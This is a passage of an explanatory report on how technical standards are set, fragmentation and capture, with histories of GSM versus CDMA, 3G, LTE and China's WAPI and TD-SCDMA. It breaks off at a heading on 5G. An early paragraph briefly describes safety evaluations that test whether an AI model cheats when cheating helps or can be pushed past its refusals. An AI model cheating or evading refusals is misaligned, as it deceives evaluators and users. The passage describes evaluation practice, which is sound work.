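# Technical standards for AI compute and safety evaluation: who sets them and whether they will fragment

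## How technical standards are set, and what fragmentation and capture mean

A technical standard is an agreed document that specifies how to build, measure, test or manage something. Paper sizes, shipping containers and the radio signals between a phone and a mast all follow standards.

Laws and international agreements on advanced artificial intelligence (AI) depend on standards more than their wording suggests. A legislature can require extra scrutiny of the most powerful models, but someone then has to settle how to count the computation that went into a model, how to rate the chips, and how to test whether the model could help a user make a weapon. These choices determine which companies the law covers, how much they spend on compliance, and whether a test result from one country is useful in another.

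Training compute is the total number of operations used to train a model. The unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, a single arithmetic step such as a multiplication. The similar-looking FLOP/s measures speed, in operations per second. Lawmakers use training compute because a developer can estimate it before training begins and because models trained with more of it have tended to be more capable. Some laws therefore set a compute threshold, an amount above which a model falls under different rules. Applying a threshold requires a convention on whether to count abandoned training runs and further training of a model that another company has already released.

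A safety evaluation is a structured test of what harmful things a model can do, what it tends to do, and what a determined user can get it to do. An evaluator might give the model a hacking exercise to test its skill, put it in a situation where cheating would help it succeed to see whether it cheats, or try different phrasings to get past its refusals. Scores depend on details such as how many attempts the model gets, which tools it has and who grades the answers. If two laboratories choose these details differently, their scores may not be comparable, even if both work carefully.

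### How a standard gains force

A standard does not bind anyone on its own, though a voluntary standard can become very hard to avoid. The International Trade Administration, a US government agency, follows trade law in calling a government's mandatory measures "technical regulations" and its voluntary ones "standards." But the American National Standards Institute's *Standards Alliance Handbook* (2022) notes that the general definition used by the international standards bodies also includes mandatory documents.

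The simplest way for a standard to gain force is market adoption. Once most phones and networks use one protocol, a manufacturer that builds to another has few customers. A buyer can also require a supplier, by contract, to hold a certificate showing that it meets a standard. Governments are large buyers, so their procurement rules can change an industry's practices without any new law. A legislature or regulator can also name a standard in law, and either require compliance or accept it as sufficient to meet a legal requirement. The European Union takes the second approach with its presumption of conformity for products that follow certain European standards.

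In *AI governance and standards* (2025), the International Chamber of Commerce (ICC), a business association, urges governments to use procurement and legal reference, and to prefer international, market-driven standards to their own requirements. The ICC speaks for companies that sell across borders and pay for each national variation, which is a reason to read its recommendation as an interested party's position, but not to doubt the costs.

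### From proposal to publication

Many international standards come from two Geneva organisations, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). The members of each are national bodies, one per country, and companies have no vote. Their joint subcommittee on AI, SC 42, wrote ISO/IEC 42001, which sets requirements for how an organisation should manage its AI work and was published in December 2023 (ISO, 2023). The American National Standards Institute (ANSI) is the subcommittee's secretariat and handles its administration, according to the cover of the standard's final draft (ISO/IEC, 2023).

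A national body that wanted SC 42 to write a new standard on testing would now follow the procedure in Part 1 of the ISO/IEC Directives (ISO/IEC, 2026). This edition is the first to give both organisations a single set of procedures.

A standards project starts with a 12-week ballot of the committee's P-members, the countries that have committed to participate and are required to vote. O-members observe and may comment. Two-thirds of the P-members voting must approve the project, and in a committee of 17 or more, at least five of them must also commit experts to the work. The count excludes abstentions and "no" votes that lack a written reason.

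The experts then write a working draft. National bodies appoint them, but they serve as individuals rather than as national representatives. Many work for organizations with a stake in the result. When the group agrees, the draft normally goes to the whole committee for at least eight weeks of comment, and the committee must respond to every comment.

The committee's chair judges whether there is consensus at this point. ISO/IEC define consensus as general agreement, without sustained opposition on substantial issues from any important part of the interests concerned, and do not require unanimity. The committee's leadership decides case by case which interests are concerned, and it may record an objection and proceed, leaving the objector to appeal. Much therefore depends on the judgement of a few people at the stage when the technical content takes shape.

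The enquiry ballot comes next and also lasts 12 weeks. Every national body may vote, including those that never joined the committee. A draft passes if at least two-thirds of the P-members' votes are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes are against. Suppose 30 P-members and 10 other countries vote. If the P-members split 20 to 10 in favour and all the others vote yes, the draft just passes. If one of the others votes no, 11 of the 40 votes are against and the draft fails. A final six-week ballot uses the same thresholds, but nobody may change the substance of the text at that stage. The committee can skip this ballot if the enquiry draft passed and needs no technical changes.

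The default ballots and comment periods take 38 weeks. Drafting takes up much of the remaining time, and ISO/IEC cancel a project that has not reached the last ballot within 36 months, with one possible extension of up to a year. This is slow for AI, as ICC concedes. A committee that wants to move faster can publish a Technical Specification instead, which skips the enquiry ballot and needs approval from two-thirds of the P-members voting. ISO/IEC can themselves publish competing Technical Specifications, provided that none conflicts with an existing International Standard.

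National bodies may then republish the text as their own standard. The Bureau of Indian Standards published an identical version, *IS/ISO/IEC 42001:2023* (2024), in July 2024. Slovenia's standards body, SIST (2026), published the European edition in May 2026, almost two and a half years after the original.

### Companies, consortia and agencies

Other standards bodies go through similar steps, and the AI Standards Hub, a British initiative, describes six stages that they all share. The bodies differ more in who gets to decide.

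States are the full members of the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a United Nations agency, and companies have a lesser role. Companies can join the European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI) directly, and larger ones have more weight in formal votes. At the IEEE, an engineers' association, individuals vote on drafts, or companies do for some projects, and a draft needs 75 per cent approval. Direct membership lets the people who will build the product help write the standard, but it also makes influence depend on who can afford to send staff.

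In an industry consortium, a few firms set up a body for one purpose and set the terms for joining. One of ICC's examples is the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, which writes specifications for recording where digital content came from. Consortia can work quickly because they don't have to wait for people who disagree with the project, but those people's objections may then surface only after publication.

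A government agency can set standards without a vote. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes drafts and takes comments, then decides the final text itself. Foreign governments have no formal role in that decision, but ICC reports that organisations in Canada and Latin America use many NIST documents.

### The trade rule

International trade law pushes governments towards common standards. The World Trade Organization's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade, in force since 1995, requires governments to base technical regulations on the relevant international standards where these exist or are close to completion. If a regulation follows such a standard and serves a recognised aim, other members must presume that it creates no unnecessary obstacle to trade unless they can show otherwise.

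The exceptions are wide. A government may depart from an international standard that would be ineffective or inappropriate for a legitimate aim, for instance because of climate, geography or a basic technological problem. Legitimate aims include national security, health, safety and the environment. ANSI gives the examples of a country with earthquakes that may want stronger building materials and a country with bad air that may want tighter limits on car emissions.

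The rule's scope is also unclear. The agreement does not list approved international bodies. A WTO committee has issued six principles for recognising an international standard, including openness, transparency and consensus, and ISO and IEC write their procedures to satisfy them. *The ‘Standard’ in the GATT/WTO TBT Agreements*, an article in the *Journal of World Trade*, finds that even the word "standard" is defined too loosely, which creates regulatory uncertainty. The agreement does not cover services or governments' own purchasing specifications. A chip is clearly a product, but a model that customers use over the internet is harder to classify, so much AI regulation may fall outside the rule.

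### Fragmentation and the coordination game

Fragmentation means that different countries or blocs require different standards for the same purpose, so one product or test result is not accepted everywhere. A large number of standards is weak evidence of fragmentation. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank and colleagues, 2025) cites a dataset of more than 1,400 AI and AI-related standards and describes firms that no longer know which to follow. This is a burden, but a firm can often follow several standards at once. It cannot do so when two authorities set incompatible requirements, and it may have to prove compliance twice when each authority rejects the other's evidence.

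Economists explain the pull towards a single standard by network effects, which make a product worth more to each user when more people use compatible ones. Michael Katz and Carl Shapiro modelled this in *Network Externalities, Competition, and Compatibility* (1985). Buyers in their model choose partly by guessing how large each network will become, so expectations can determine which network wins. They also found that firms with large networks or strong reputations tend to resist compatibility, even where society would gain from it, while small firms tend to want it. Switching costs, which are what users must spend on new equipment, retraining or fresh certificates to change standards, work against the pull towards a single standard.

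Joseph Farrell and Garth Saloner studied the bargaining problem in *Coordination through Committees and Markets* (1988). Two parties each prefer their own standard, but either would rather accept the other's than split. As an invented example, suppose each of two blocs gets 20 from using its own standard but only 10 from using the other's, because of licence fees and a lost head start. Each gets a further 30 if both use the same standard.

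| | B uses A's standard | B uses B's standard |
|---|---|---|
| **A uses A's standard** | A 50, B 40 | A 20, B 20 |
| **A uses B's standard** | A 10, B 10 | A 40, B 50 |

Once both blocs share a standard, neither gains by leaving it. Agreeing on one is hard because each would like the other to give way. If they choose at the same moment and neither can predict the other, the balanced strategy is to insist on one's own standard two times in three. They then end up on different standards five times in nine, four because both insist and one because both give way. Each averages 30, less than the 40 it would get if it accepted the other's standard and both sides knew it would.

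Farrell and Saloner compared committee negotiations with a market race, in which one side commits to a standard and hopes the other will follow. In their model, the committee reaches agreement more often but more slowly, and its results are better even after accounting for the delay. A mixture, in which the parties negotiate but can also leave the talks and build to their own standard, does better still. The model omits much that matters between states. A government that wants to keep a rival's technology off its networks may place no value on sharing a standard, in which case the model's payoffs don't describe its choice.

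Switching costs can keep standards split. If each bloc has already built its own network and switching costs 25, a bloc that switches gets 40 minus 25, or 15, while staying put yields 20. Both therefore stay put, although one bloc's move would raise their combined payoff from 40 to 65. The bloc that keeps its standard would gain 30 from the other's move, enough to compensate the other for switching if they could agree on a deal. In *Standardization, Compatibility, and Innovation* (1985), Farrell and Saloner found a related kind of inertia, in which firms may all stay with an old standard even though all would prefer the new one, because none is sure that the others will follow.

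### Interface standards and measurement standards

All this fits interface standards best, which let products work together. GSM, the European mobile system of the 1990s, did this for phones and networks. When such standards split, products fail to connect, and customers notice at once.

A measurement standard fixes how people measure or test a property, so that they can compare results. When measurement standards split, the product still works, but the developer has to run a second test and keep a second set of records, and regulators in two countries hold results they cannot compare. A large company can manage the extra work. The split may go unnoticed for a while, because both regulators can truthfully report that the developer has evaluated its model.

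In the table, this means a smaller bonus for agreement. If the bonus falls from 30 to 8 and there are no switching costs, A gets 28 and B gets 18 when both blocs use A's standard. B would get 20 by keeping its own, so it refuses to switch, and A refuses B's standard for the same reason. The blocs then use different standards even with perfect information, although agreement would still be worth more in total (46 rather than 40). Without side payments, a shared standard lasts only if the bloc that switches gains more from sharing than it gives up by abandoning its own standard. Measurement standards will meet that condition less often than interface standards do.

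They are also easier to work around, because a regulator can accept a foreign laboratory's results without adopting its method. ICC favours this arrangement, called mutual recognition. A table can convert lengths and weights between systems, but no table converts a score on one test of hacking skill into a score on another, so recognition there depends on trust in the foreign laboratory. Some duplication is also worthwhile, because a second test, built differently, may catch what the first one missed.

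AI needs standards of both kinds. Yoo (2026), in *The Role of Standards in Enabling the AI Stack*, observes that AI products increasingly come from chains of firms, in which different firms supply the data, develop the model, adapt it and deploy it. Yoo wants standards to define what passes between these firms and how to validate the result. Counting training compute and running safety evaluations are both forms of measurement.

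### Recognising capture

Capture means that a company, a group of companies or a government shapes a standard to serve its own interest, against the standard's purpose. Pursuing an interest is not capture by itself, because everyone who joins a standards committee has one. ICC complains of participants who use the drafting to promote policy or trade agendas, and its own members have commercial agendas. A firm captures a standard if it gets a test weakened so that its own product will pass, but not if it persuades the committee to adopt a sound method of its own.

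Motives are hard to see from outside, so observers have to rely on indirect signs of capture. One is a concentration of votes or editorships, which becomes visible only after someone traces subsidiaries and consultants back to whoever pays them. ISO and IEC give each country one vote, which limits what a single government can do, but a multinational may have staff in several national delegations. Undisclosed affiliation is a stronger sign, because other members cannot discount an interest they do not know about. ISO/IEC require chairs, convenors and editors to set aside any national position, but the requirement does not mention employers.

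The content of a standard can also reveal capture, when only one party can meet the rules cheaply. It might require a patented technique, or a test that needs data only one company holds. ISO/IEC ask known patent holders to offer licences on reasonable and non-discriminatory terms, which helps competitors use the technique but doesn't give them access to the data.

Any of these signs can have an innocent explanation. The company with the most engineers may edit the draft because nobody else volunteered, and the expensive test may be the only one that works. It helps to find out whether anyone proposed a cheaper or stricter alternative, and what answer they got. At ISO and IEC, the comments and replies are written, but the secretariat circulates them to committee members, not the public.

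## Europe's GSM, American CDMA and the dispute over third-generation mobile

The first mobile phone networks were analogue, and governments chose the technology country by country. Most western European countries had one system each, and many of these did not work with their neighbours', as Gandal, Salant and Waverman recount in *Standards in wireless telephone networks* (2003). The United States had a single standard because the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US telecommunications regulator, required every cellular operator to use the Advanced Mobile Phone Service (AMPS). The FCC later wrote in the Federal Register (2002) that it had wanted customers to be able to use one handset in any city and with either of the two local operators.

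When mobile radio went digital, Europe and the United States swapped positions. Europe settled on one standard, GSM, while the FCC let operators choose. The split lasted through the second generation of mobile networks (2G), which carried digital voice, and the third (3G), which added faster data.

### How Europe settled on GSM

In 1982 the European Conference of Postal and Telecommunications Administrations (CEPT), a body of national telephone authorities, set up the Groupe Spécial Mobile to design a common digital system. According to *Operators' cooperation in early GSM standardisation* (Dupuis, 2007), Nordic and Dutch operators had proposed it, and the typical operator of the time was a state-owned monopoly that also acted as regulator and protected its country's equipment maker. Only a dozen or so organisations therefore had to agree, but most of them had a domestic supplier to protect.

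The group agreed on the basic technical parameters in February 1987. In June, national ministers adopted *Council Directive 87/372/EEC* (1987), which obliged member states to reserve two 9 MHz blocks of spectrum exclusively for the new service by 1 January 1991, and to plan for the service to take over the rest of the band as demand grew. In September, operators from 13 countries signed a memorandum of understanding committing to buy GSM networks and open them in 1991.

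The memorandum addressed a problem that a technical specification cannot solve. Manufacturers did not want to develop equipment without orders, and operators could not order equipment that did not exist. According to Ericsson's *All agreed*, a dated promise from many buyers at once gave the industry a market to plan for. Stephen Temple's *GSM MOU* (2007) calls the memorandum pivotal but also lists other causes, including the reserved spectrum and governments' decisions to license two competing operators. His mention of other causes is notable because he was a British official who helped bring the memorandum about.

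CEPT handed the work in 1989 to the newly founded ETSI, which finished the specifications. GSM had about a million users by early 1994 and passed 100 million in 1998, according to *Our history* by GSMA, the operators' association that grew out of the memorandum. Much of that growth was outside Europe. One explanation, from *Market and committee based mechanisms in the creation and diffusion*, is that when a large region commits to one standard, forecasts of its user base jump at once, and other countries adopt the standard because of those forecasts. Expectations play the same role in Katz and Shapiro's model.

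### Time slots and codes

The FCC declined to set a digital standard in 1988. Ismail (2010), in a history written for the agency, quotes its view that intervention would be "premature" and that industry was better placed to judge the technologies. The FCC also wanted to avoid the delay of a formal rulemaking. The American industry agreed in 1989 on a form of time-division radio.

Mobile systems have to share spectrum among many callers. Time-division multiple access (TDMA) lets them take turns. GSM divides each radio channel into eight time slots, and each phone sends a short burst in its own slot. The slots come round so quickly that callers hear continuous speech. The American version of TDMA, which was similar to GSM but incompatible with it, put three calls on a channel that had carried one analogue call. RCR Wireless, a trade publication, reports that nobody made GSM equipment for the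 frequency band American cellular operators used, so they could not simply buy GSM.

Code-division multiple access (CDMA) lets all the phones transmit at once on the same wide channel and gives each one a code that the base station uses to separate the signals. Suppose phone A has the code (+1, +1) and phone B has (+1, −1). To send a 1, a phone transmits its code, and to send a 0 it transmits the code with the signs reversed. If A sends a 1 and B sends a 0, A transmits (+1, +1) and B transmits (−1, +1). The base station receives the sum, (0, +2). It multiplies this by A's code, term by term, and adds the results. The total is +2, and a positive total means A sent a 1. The same operation with B's code gives −2, so B sent a 0.

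Real codes are much longer and the signals do not line up perfectly, so every call adds a little noise to the others. A phone close to the mast would drown out a distant one unless the network constantly adjusted each phone's power. In return, pauses in one person's speech leave room for other callers, and neighbouring cells can use the same frequencies.

Qualcomm, then a small company in San Diego, demonstrated CDMA to the operator PacTel in 1989. The industry had just agreed on TDMA, which promised three times the capacity of analogue, while Qualcomm was offering up to twenty times (Bradsher, 1990, *Can Cellular Phone Companies Agree On a New Standard for Transmission?*). *The Qualcomm CDMA Digital Cellular System* (Karn, 1993) later put the figure at 10 to 15 times. Both CDMA figures came from Qualcomm, which was selling the system, and many engineers doubted that it would work in a large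 network at all. The Los Angeles Times (1990) reported complaints that PacTel and CDMA's other supporters were harming the industry by departing from the TDMA agreement, but the agreement was voluntary, so they were free to do so. The US industry approved CDMA as a second standard in 1993.

### One standard or several: the evidence

Cabral and Kretschmer report in *Standards battles and public policy* that digital phones at first spread faster in Europe than in the US, at roughly comparable prices, and that European customers could more easily use their phones abroad or outside their own operator's area. They cite statistical studies by Gruber and Verboven (2001) and by Koski and Kretschmer (2005) for this, and add that both gaps had largely closed by the time they wrote.

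It is hard to say how much of Europe's early lead came from having a single standard. The FCC did not finish its first auction of spectrum for the new digital services until March 1995, and Gandal and colleagues note that every country in Europe had at least one GSM operator by then. Because the American digital market started later, it would have trailed Europe's under any standards policy. Charging rules also differed, since American customers usually paid to receive calls as well as to make them. Gandal and colleagues list such rules among the factors a proper comparison would have to separate out. They make no statistical estimates and leave the question to later research.

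They do make a theoretical point that weakens the usual case for a single standard. A GSM customer can call a CDMA customer as long as the two networks are connected, so interconnection supplies much of the network effect without a common radio standard. The remaining benefits of a common standard are the convenience of using one handset everywhere, which matters less once each network has national coverage, and the lower cost of making equipment in larger volumes.

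The evidence on that last benefit is mixed. According to figures Ismail cites, GSM accounted for 58 per cent of the 98.6 million digital phones produced in 1997, and Motorola's share of the US market fell from 60 per cent in 1994 to 34 per cent in 1998 as Nokia and Ericsson grew. Yet chip costs for American TDMA phones fell in step with those for GSM phones, although TDMA had 60 million subscribers against GSM's 273 million. One analyst concluded from this that a market much smaller than GSM's is large enough to achieve the full savings from scale. Motorola was also slow to move from analogue to digital handsets, a problem that a common standard would not have solved.

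Americans later paid less per minute and talked for longer than Europeans, which the FCC cited in 2009 as a sign that American customers were doing well. This comparison overstates the American advantage because American figures include minutes spent on incoming calls. European subscription figures are also too high, because they count people with several prepaid SIM cards more than once.

The best argument for the American approach is that both main 3G designs used code division, which had survived because the FCC had not imposed a single standard in 1988. In Cabral and Kretschmer's model of this trade-off between speed and discovery, one customer arrives in each period and picks one of two standards. The customer gets a value of 1 from the standard they prefer and 0 from the other, plus *w* for each existing user of the standard they choose. Once one standard leads by more than 1/*w* users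 (ten if *w* is 0.1), even people who prefer its rival will join it, and the market locks in for good.

More than half of all customers prefer one of the standards, which makes it the better one, but the government doesn't know which it is. A government that cares only about today's users should back the leader, since a new customer adds most value on the larger network. One that cares only about future users should steer enough customers to the laggard to halve the lead, so if the leader were eight customers ahead, it would send the next four to the laggard. If the leader is better, it will probably win anyway, and if it isn't, the delay gives people time to find out. A government that cares about both groups may do best to stay out.

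Both policies are therefore defensible, but the model does not prove either one right. It leaves out the research that firms do to improve a standard, which is the focus of Cabral and Salant's *Evolving Technologies and Standards Regulation*. They argue that under a single standard each firm can free-ride on improvements that others pay for, so all of them invest less. The additional research may then justify the drawbacks of keeping two standards.

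The free market and a government mandate both helped CDMA survive. South Korea's government chose CDMA as its national standard in the 1990s, which gave Qualcomm an important early customer base. European laboratories were also studying code division, and might have brought it into 3G without an American example. But Qualcomm's commercial networks settled the argument over whether the technique worked at scale, and they could hardly have done so in the US if the FCC had made the industry's 1989 choice compulsory.

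### Essential patents

A patent is essential to a standard when nobody can build a compliant product without using the invention. Before a committee chooses a technique for the standard, the invention competes with other ways of doing the same job. If the next best technique would add 50 cents to the cost of a phone, a manufacturer would pay at most 50 cents to use the patented one. Once the standard includes the patented technique, the manufacturer must get a licence or leave the market, and the patent's owner can demand much more.

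Standards bodies try to prevent this by asking patent owners to promise licences on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory (FRAND) terms. The owner agrees to license anyone who wants to implement the standard, at a reasonable price and without favouring some applicants over others in similar positions. ETSI adopted such a policy in 1994, but it does not set prices or check whether the patents that companies declare essential really are. Patent owners and implementers negotiate in private and go to court if they fail to agree.

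Temple recalls that France and Germany, two of GSM's pioneers, planned to share the patents from their joint research programme without royalties, and that the operators' memorandum tried to extend equal terms to other suppliers but "did not entirely succeed". *Intellectual Property Rights, Strategic Technology Agreements and Market Structure* (Bekkers, Duysters and Verspagen, 2000) studied the patents in GSM using a database that combined international patent records with manufacturers' declarations to ETSI. GSM's designers had paid close attention to patents, mainly so that no single owner could block the standard, but the finished standard still contained many essential patents.

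Motorola, an American company, held more GSM patents than anyone else. It had refused the operators' original terms and preferred to swap licences with firms whose patents it needed, chiefly Ericsson, Nokia, Siemens and Alcatel. These swaps, called cross-licences, may involve little or no money. Motorola and those four firms came to dominate the GSM equipment market. A manufacturer with no patents to trade had to negotiate with each owner and pay cash, which put many Asian handset makers at a disadvantage in the early years. GSM was an open standard in that anyone could read the specification, but the cost of using it depended on what a company could offer in return.

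That gave companies a reason to get their own patents into the next standard. *An empirical study on the determinants of essential patent claims* (Bekkers, Bongard and Nuvolari, 2011) compared patents that owners claimed as essential to the main European 3G design with randomly chosen patents from the same years and technical fields. Technically valuable patents were more likely to be claimed as essential, but the owner's involvement in writing the standard was a stronger predictor. This fits the suspicion that companies steer standards towards their own patents, but it also fits the more innocent explanation that the firms attending the meetings are the ones working on the problems the standard has to solve.

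FRAND promises also left open what a patent owner could do when licensing talks broke down. In 2014, more than twenty years after the first GSM networks opened, the European Commission found in *Case AT.39985* that Motorola had broken competition law by enforcing a German court order against Apple over a patent essential to GPRS, the data service added to GSM. Apple had already agreed to take a licence at a rate that a German court would set. The Commission imposed no fine because the law had been unclear.

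### Two designs for the third generation

Europe and Japan wanted a single 3G design on one worldwide band, according to *Wireless Infrastructure (2015)*. They backed Wideband CDMA (WCDMA), which used a new radio system but could connect to the core of a GSM network. Qualcomm and the American CDMA operators backed CDMA2000, an upgrade of their existing system. The two designs were similar but differed in details such as how fast they transmitted their codes and how base stations kept time, so a phone built for one did not work on the other.

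Gandal and colleagues suggest a commercial motive for Europe's preference. CDMA2000 would have given existing CDMA suppliers a head start in cost and time, while WCDMA put all suppliers on an equal footing. They also criticise ETSI's procedure, in which a proposal needed 71 per cent of votes weighted by members' European turnover. Qualcomm had no significant revenue in Europe and therefore little say. This looks suspicious by the signs of capture described earlier, because the voting rule favoured European manufacturers and the outcome removed a foreign rival's advantage. But European operators had their own reason to want a system that fitted their GSM networks, and the manufacturers were split between two designs. In January 1998 neither design reached 71 per cent, and ETSI adopted a compromise that used WCDMA for most of the spectrum and the other design for the rest.

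Qualcomm had leverage because WCDMA also relied on code division, on which it held patents. It announced that it would not license them for WCDMA unless the two designs converged on terms it considered fair. Ericsson, which had been suing Qualcomm over CDMA patents since 1996, also refused to compromise. The ITU, which was assembling a global 3G standard, could not adopt a technology whose patents were unavailable. In December 1998 it warned that it might exclude every CDMA proposal.

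Ericsson and Qualcomm settled in March 1999, dropping their lawsuits and cross-licensing their CDMA patents. Ericsson also bought Qualcomm's network equipment business. Both companies endorsed a single CDMA standard with several optional modes, which in practice meant that WCDMA and CDMA2000 would both go ahead. After complaints from Qualcomm, the EU accepted that operators could use any 3G technology on the ITU's list. Gandal and colleagues think this had almost no practical effect because European operators wanted WCDMA anyway, though it may have encouraged the licensing deals.

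In 2000 the ITU approved five radio interfaces as a single international standard, IMT-2000. They included WCDMA and CDMA2000, which remained incompatible with each other, and a third interface that included China's own design. A government could now follow the international standard, in line with trade rules, and still choose a technology that its neighbour's phones could not use.

Separate groups maintained the two main designs. ETSI and standards bodies from Japan, South Korea and the US founded the Third Generation Partnership Project (3GPP) in December 1998 to develop WCDMA. A similar alliance, 3GPP2, followed in January 1999 for CDMA2000. The Japanese and Korean bodies belonged to both, as did many companies, and Japan had operators on each side, so the division was more between technologies than between countries.

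CDMA2000 took an early lead. Gandal and colleagues report almost 32 million subscribers worldwide at the end of January 2003, against 160,000 for WCDMA, and warn that Europe's commitment could prove very costly. No operator in the EU had met the official date for launching 3G. But these figures made CDMA2000 look stronger than it was, because existing CDMA networks could move to it with a fairly simple upgrade, while a WCDMA operator had to build a new radio network. By 2006 WCDMA had almost 100 million connections, according to the GSMA. GSM already had three-quarters of the world mobile market in 2005, and most GSM operators had an obvious reason to choose WCDMA next.

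### Convergence on LTE

The split ended with the fourth generation. 3GPP's design, Long Term Evolution (LTE), replaced code division with a technique that spreads data across many narrow frequencies at once. 3GPP2 prepared a rival design, Ultra Mobile Broadband, that used a similar technique. For the first time since the 1980s, neither side could move to the next generation by cheaply upgrading its existing radio equipment.

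The move to LTE lowered the switching costs that had kept the camps apart. At the start of 3G, CDMA operators had good reason to stay with their own camp, because CDMA2000 let them reuse much of what they had. With LTE they had to buy new radio equipment whichever side they chose, so joining the other side added much less cost. Because the GSM camp was larger, everyone also expected its standard to win.

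Verizon Wireless, the largest American CDMA operator, chose LTE in late 2007. Vodafone, which owned 45 per cent of Verizon Wireless, ran GSM and WCDMA networks in Europe and wanted a common system. Qualcomm abandoned its own standard, Ultra Mobile Broadband, in November 2008. It held patents that LTE needed, so royalties from LTE would compensate it. 3GPP also specified ways for phones to move between LTE and older CDMA networks, so operators could convert gradually.

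The first commercial LTE networks opened in 2009, and by 2013 there were more than 250 in almost 100 countries. The contest over what to build next had lasted fifteen years, from the American industry's approval of CDMA in 1993 to Qualcomm's withdrawal in 2008. The old equipment stayed in use for longer, and Verizon did not shut down its CDMA network until the end of 2022.

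## China's Wi-Fi and mobile standards, and the single 5G standard

While the GSM and CDMA camps still backed rival standards, China began to write its own for Wi-Fi and third-generation mobile. Chinese factories relied on foreign technology, and most of the country's high-tech manufacturers had profit margins of only 2 to 3 per cent, according to *WAPI* (Gao, 2008). National standards could lower royalties and give domestic firms a head start.

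### A mandatory Wi-Fi standard

Early Wi-Fi had weak security because everyone on a network shared one short key, which an eavesdropper could work out. In 2001 China's Ministry of Information Industry set up a group of companies and research institutes to design a replacement, which became WAPI (WLAN Authentication and Privacy Infrastructure). Under WAPI, a central server checks the identity of both the user's device and the access point, and a cipher then scrambles the traffic between them. The IEEE, whose 802.11 standards define Wi-Fi, was also writing a fix, 802.11i.

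In November 2003 the Chinese government banned the manufacture, import and sale of wireless networking equipment that did not comply with WAPI. The ban was due to start within days, but officials gave foreign companies until June 2004. They also treated the cipher as a state secret and released it to only eleven Chinese companies, among them Huawei and Lenovo. A foreign manufacturer had to make a deal with one of the eleven, often a competitor, which had no duty to offer a fair price and might learn confidential details of the manufacturer's chips. The security flaw was real, but fixing it did not require making foreign manufacturers go through Chinese companies, and the terms of that arrangement are better evidence of capture than anything in WAPI's design.

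Intel announced that it had no plans to sell WAPI chips, and the Wi-Fi Alliance, an industry association, threatened to stop shipments to China. In March 2004 the US secretaries of state and commerce and the US trade representative wrote to two Chinese vice-premiers that the mandate set a dangerous precedent for using standards as trade barriers. By April only one company, Founder, had certified products that China could use instead, and two Chinese officials said that Founder's access points were expensive and did not work with existing Wi-Fi.

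On 21 April China agreed to suspend the mandate indefinitely, revise WAPI and work through international standards bodies. In return, Gao reports, the United States promised to relax some controls on high-tech exports and to support China's bid for "market economy status" at the World Trade Organization. China also promised to remain neutral between 3G technologies, according to Internet News' *China Backs Down on WAPI Deadline*.

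China asked ISO and IEC to adopt WAPI that July. The US denied visas to three of the five Chinese experts due at the first meeting, in Florida, and the organisers of the next meeting dropped WAPI from the agenda. Members voted on both designs in a ballot that closed in March 2006. WAPI received 8 of 30 votes, and 802.11i received 24 of 31.

Some members objected that China had developed WAPI behind closed doors and that an undisclosed cipher might contain a back door. China had published the cipher only in January, near the end of a five-month ballot. WAPI was also at a disadvantage on compatibility, because the IEEE estimated that more than 200 million devices could already use 802.11i. China appealed and accused the IEEE of intimidation, and some other members had noticed its heavy lobbying. The complaints about visas and agendas had some substance, but those problems can hardly explain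 such a wide margin.

WAPI survived within China in narrower forms. In December 2005 the government told public bodies to favour Chinese wireless technology in their purchases, which it could do because China had not accepted the WTO's procurement rules. In 2009 officials began to approve phones with Wi-Fi only if they also supported WAPI. The WTO's *Questions and Comments from the United States to China* (2009) records a US complaint that no published document contained this rule. The US asked China to explain why the international standard would be "ineffective or inappropriate", the grounds on which trade law allows a government to depart from one.

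A phone with both systems still worked everywhere, so this later rule added a cost without splitting the market. China submitted WAPI to ISO again in 2010 and withdrew it in 2011. But the technology has not disappeared. In July 2025 the WAPI Alliance, an industry group, published *Guides to Wireless Local Area Network Product Engineering Implementation* (2025), which covers using WAPI with the Wi-Fi 7 standard.

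### China Mobile's expensive 3G network

State-owned Datang worked with the German company Siemens to develop TD-SCDMA, the Chinese 3G design that the ITU had approved in 2000. WCDMA and CDMA2000 normally used separate frequencies for sending and receiving, while TD-SCDMA used one band and switched direction many times a second. TD-SCDMA therefore did not need a matching pair of bands, and an operator could give more time to downloads than to uploads.

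The ministry endorsed TD-SCDMA as a national standard in January 2006 but repeatedly postponed 3G licences. When it issued them in January 2009, it assigned TD-SCDMA, the least mature of the three technologies, to China Mobile, the world's largest operator and the Chinese company best able to absorb the losses. It let the two smaller operators use WCDMA and CDMA2000, so China could say that it had admitted every technology, as it had promised in 2004.

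Those losses were large but hard to measure. Few manufacturers wanted to make phones for a single operator, so China Mobile offered them money to do it, according to the 3G4G Blog's *TD-SCDMA Politics* (2009). *TD-SCDMA is calculated*, an article reposted by Alibaba Cloud, cites unnamed reports that 200 billion (presumably yuan) invested in the network would never be recovered. That figure is a rough indication at best. The article also quotes people who blamed TD-SCDMA for holding back the whole Chinese telecoms market, a loss that would not appear in China Mobile's accounts.

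It is less clear what China got in return. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, argues in *The Rise of China in Technology Standards* that China's own standards generally failed in the market but worked as a trade tool, because the possibility of a rival standard gave Chinese manufacturers leverage over royalties. There is good reason to doubt this for TD-SCDMA, because foreign companies held most of its patents and Qualcomm told RCR Wireless in 2006 that it charged the same rates whichever CDMA standard a licensee used. The threat of a Chinese standard may still have lowered rates in private deals.

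The gain in skills is easier to see, because Chinese companies learned to design and run a complete mobile system. Foreign firms wanted some of that experience. In April 2010 Ericsson signed a cooperation agreement with Datang and planned to build Datang's radio equipment into its own 3G products, according to the 3G4G Blog's *Softbank and Ericsson for TD-LTE as well* (2010). By then China was promoting a successor, TD-LTE, which also sent and received on one band.

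3GPP made TD-LTE one of LTE's two modes. The modes shared most of their design, so a chipmaker could support both at little extra cost. Operators in India and Japan that held unpaired spectrum became interested in TD-LTE, and China Mobile finally had a network technology with customers abroad. Chinese chipmakers gained less because Qualcomm still came to dominate smartphone chips in China, as Nakagawa notes.

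Marukawa (2014), reviewing China's mobile strategy for the National Bureau of Asian Research, an American research institute, concludes that winning a standards war had become less rewarding. He argues that governments and firms fight hardest when they expect a large market and when switching between standards is expensive. LTE reduced the cost of switching because one phone could support both of its modes.

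### How 3GPP chose the 5G codes

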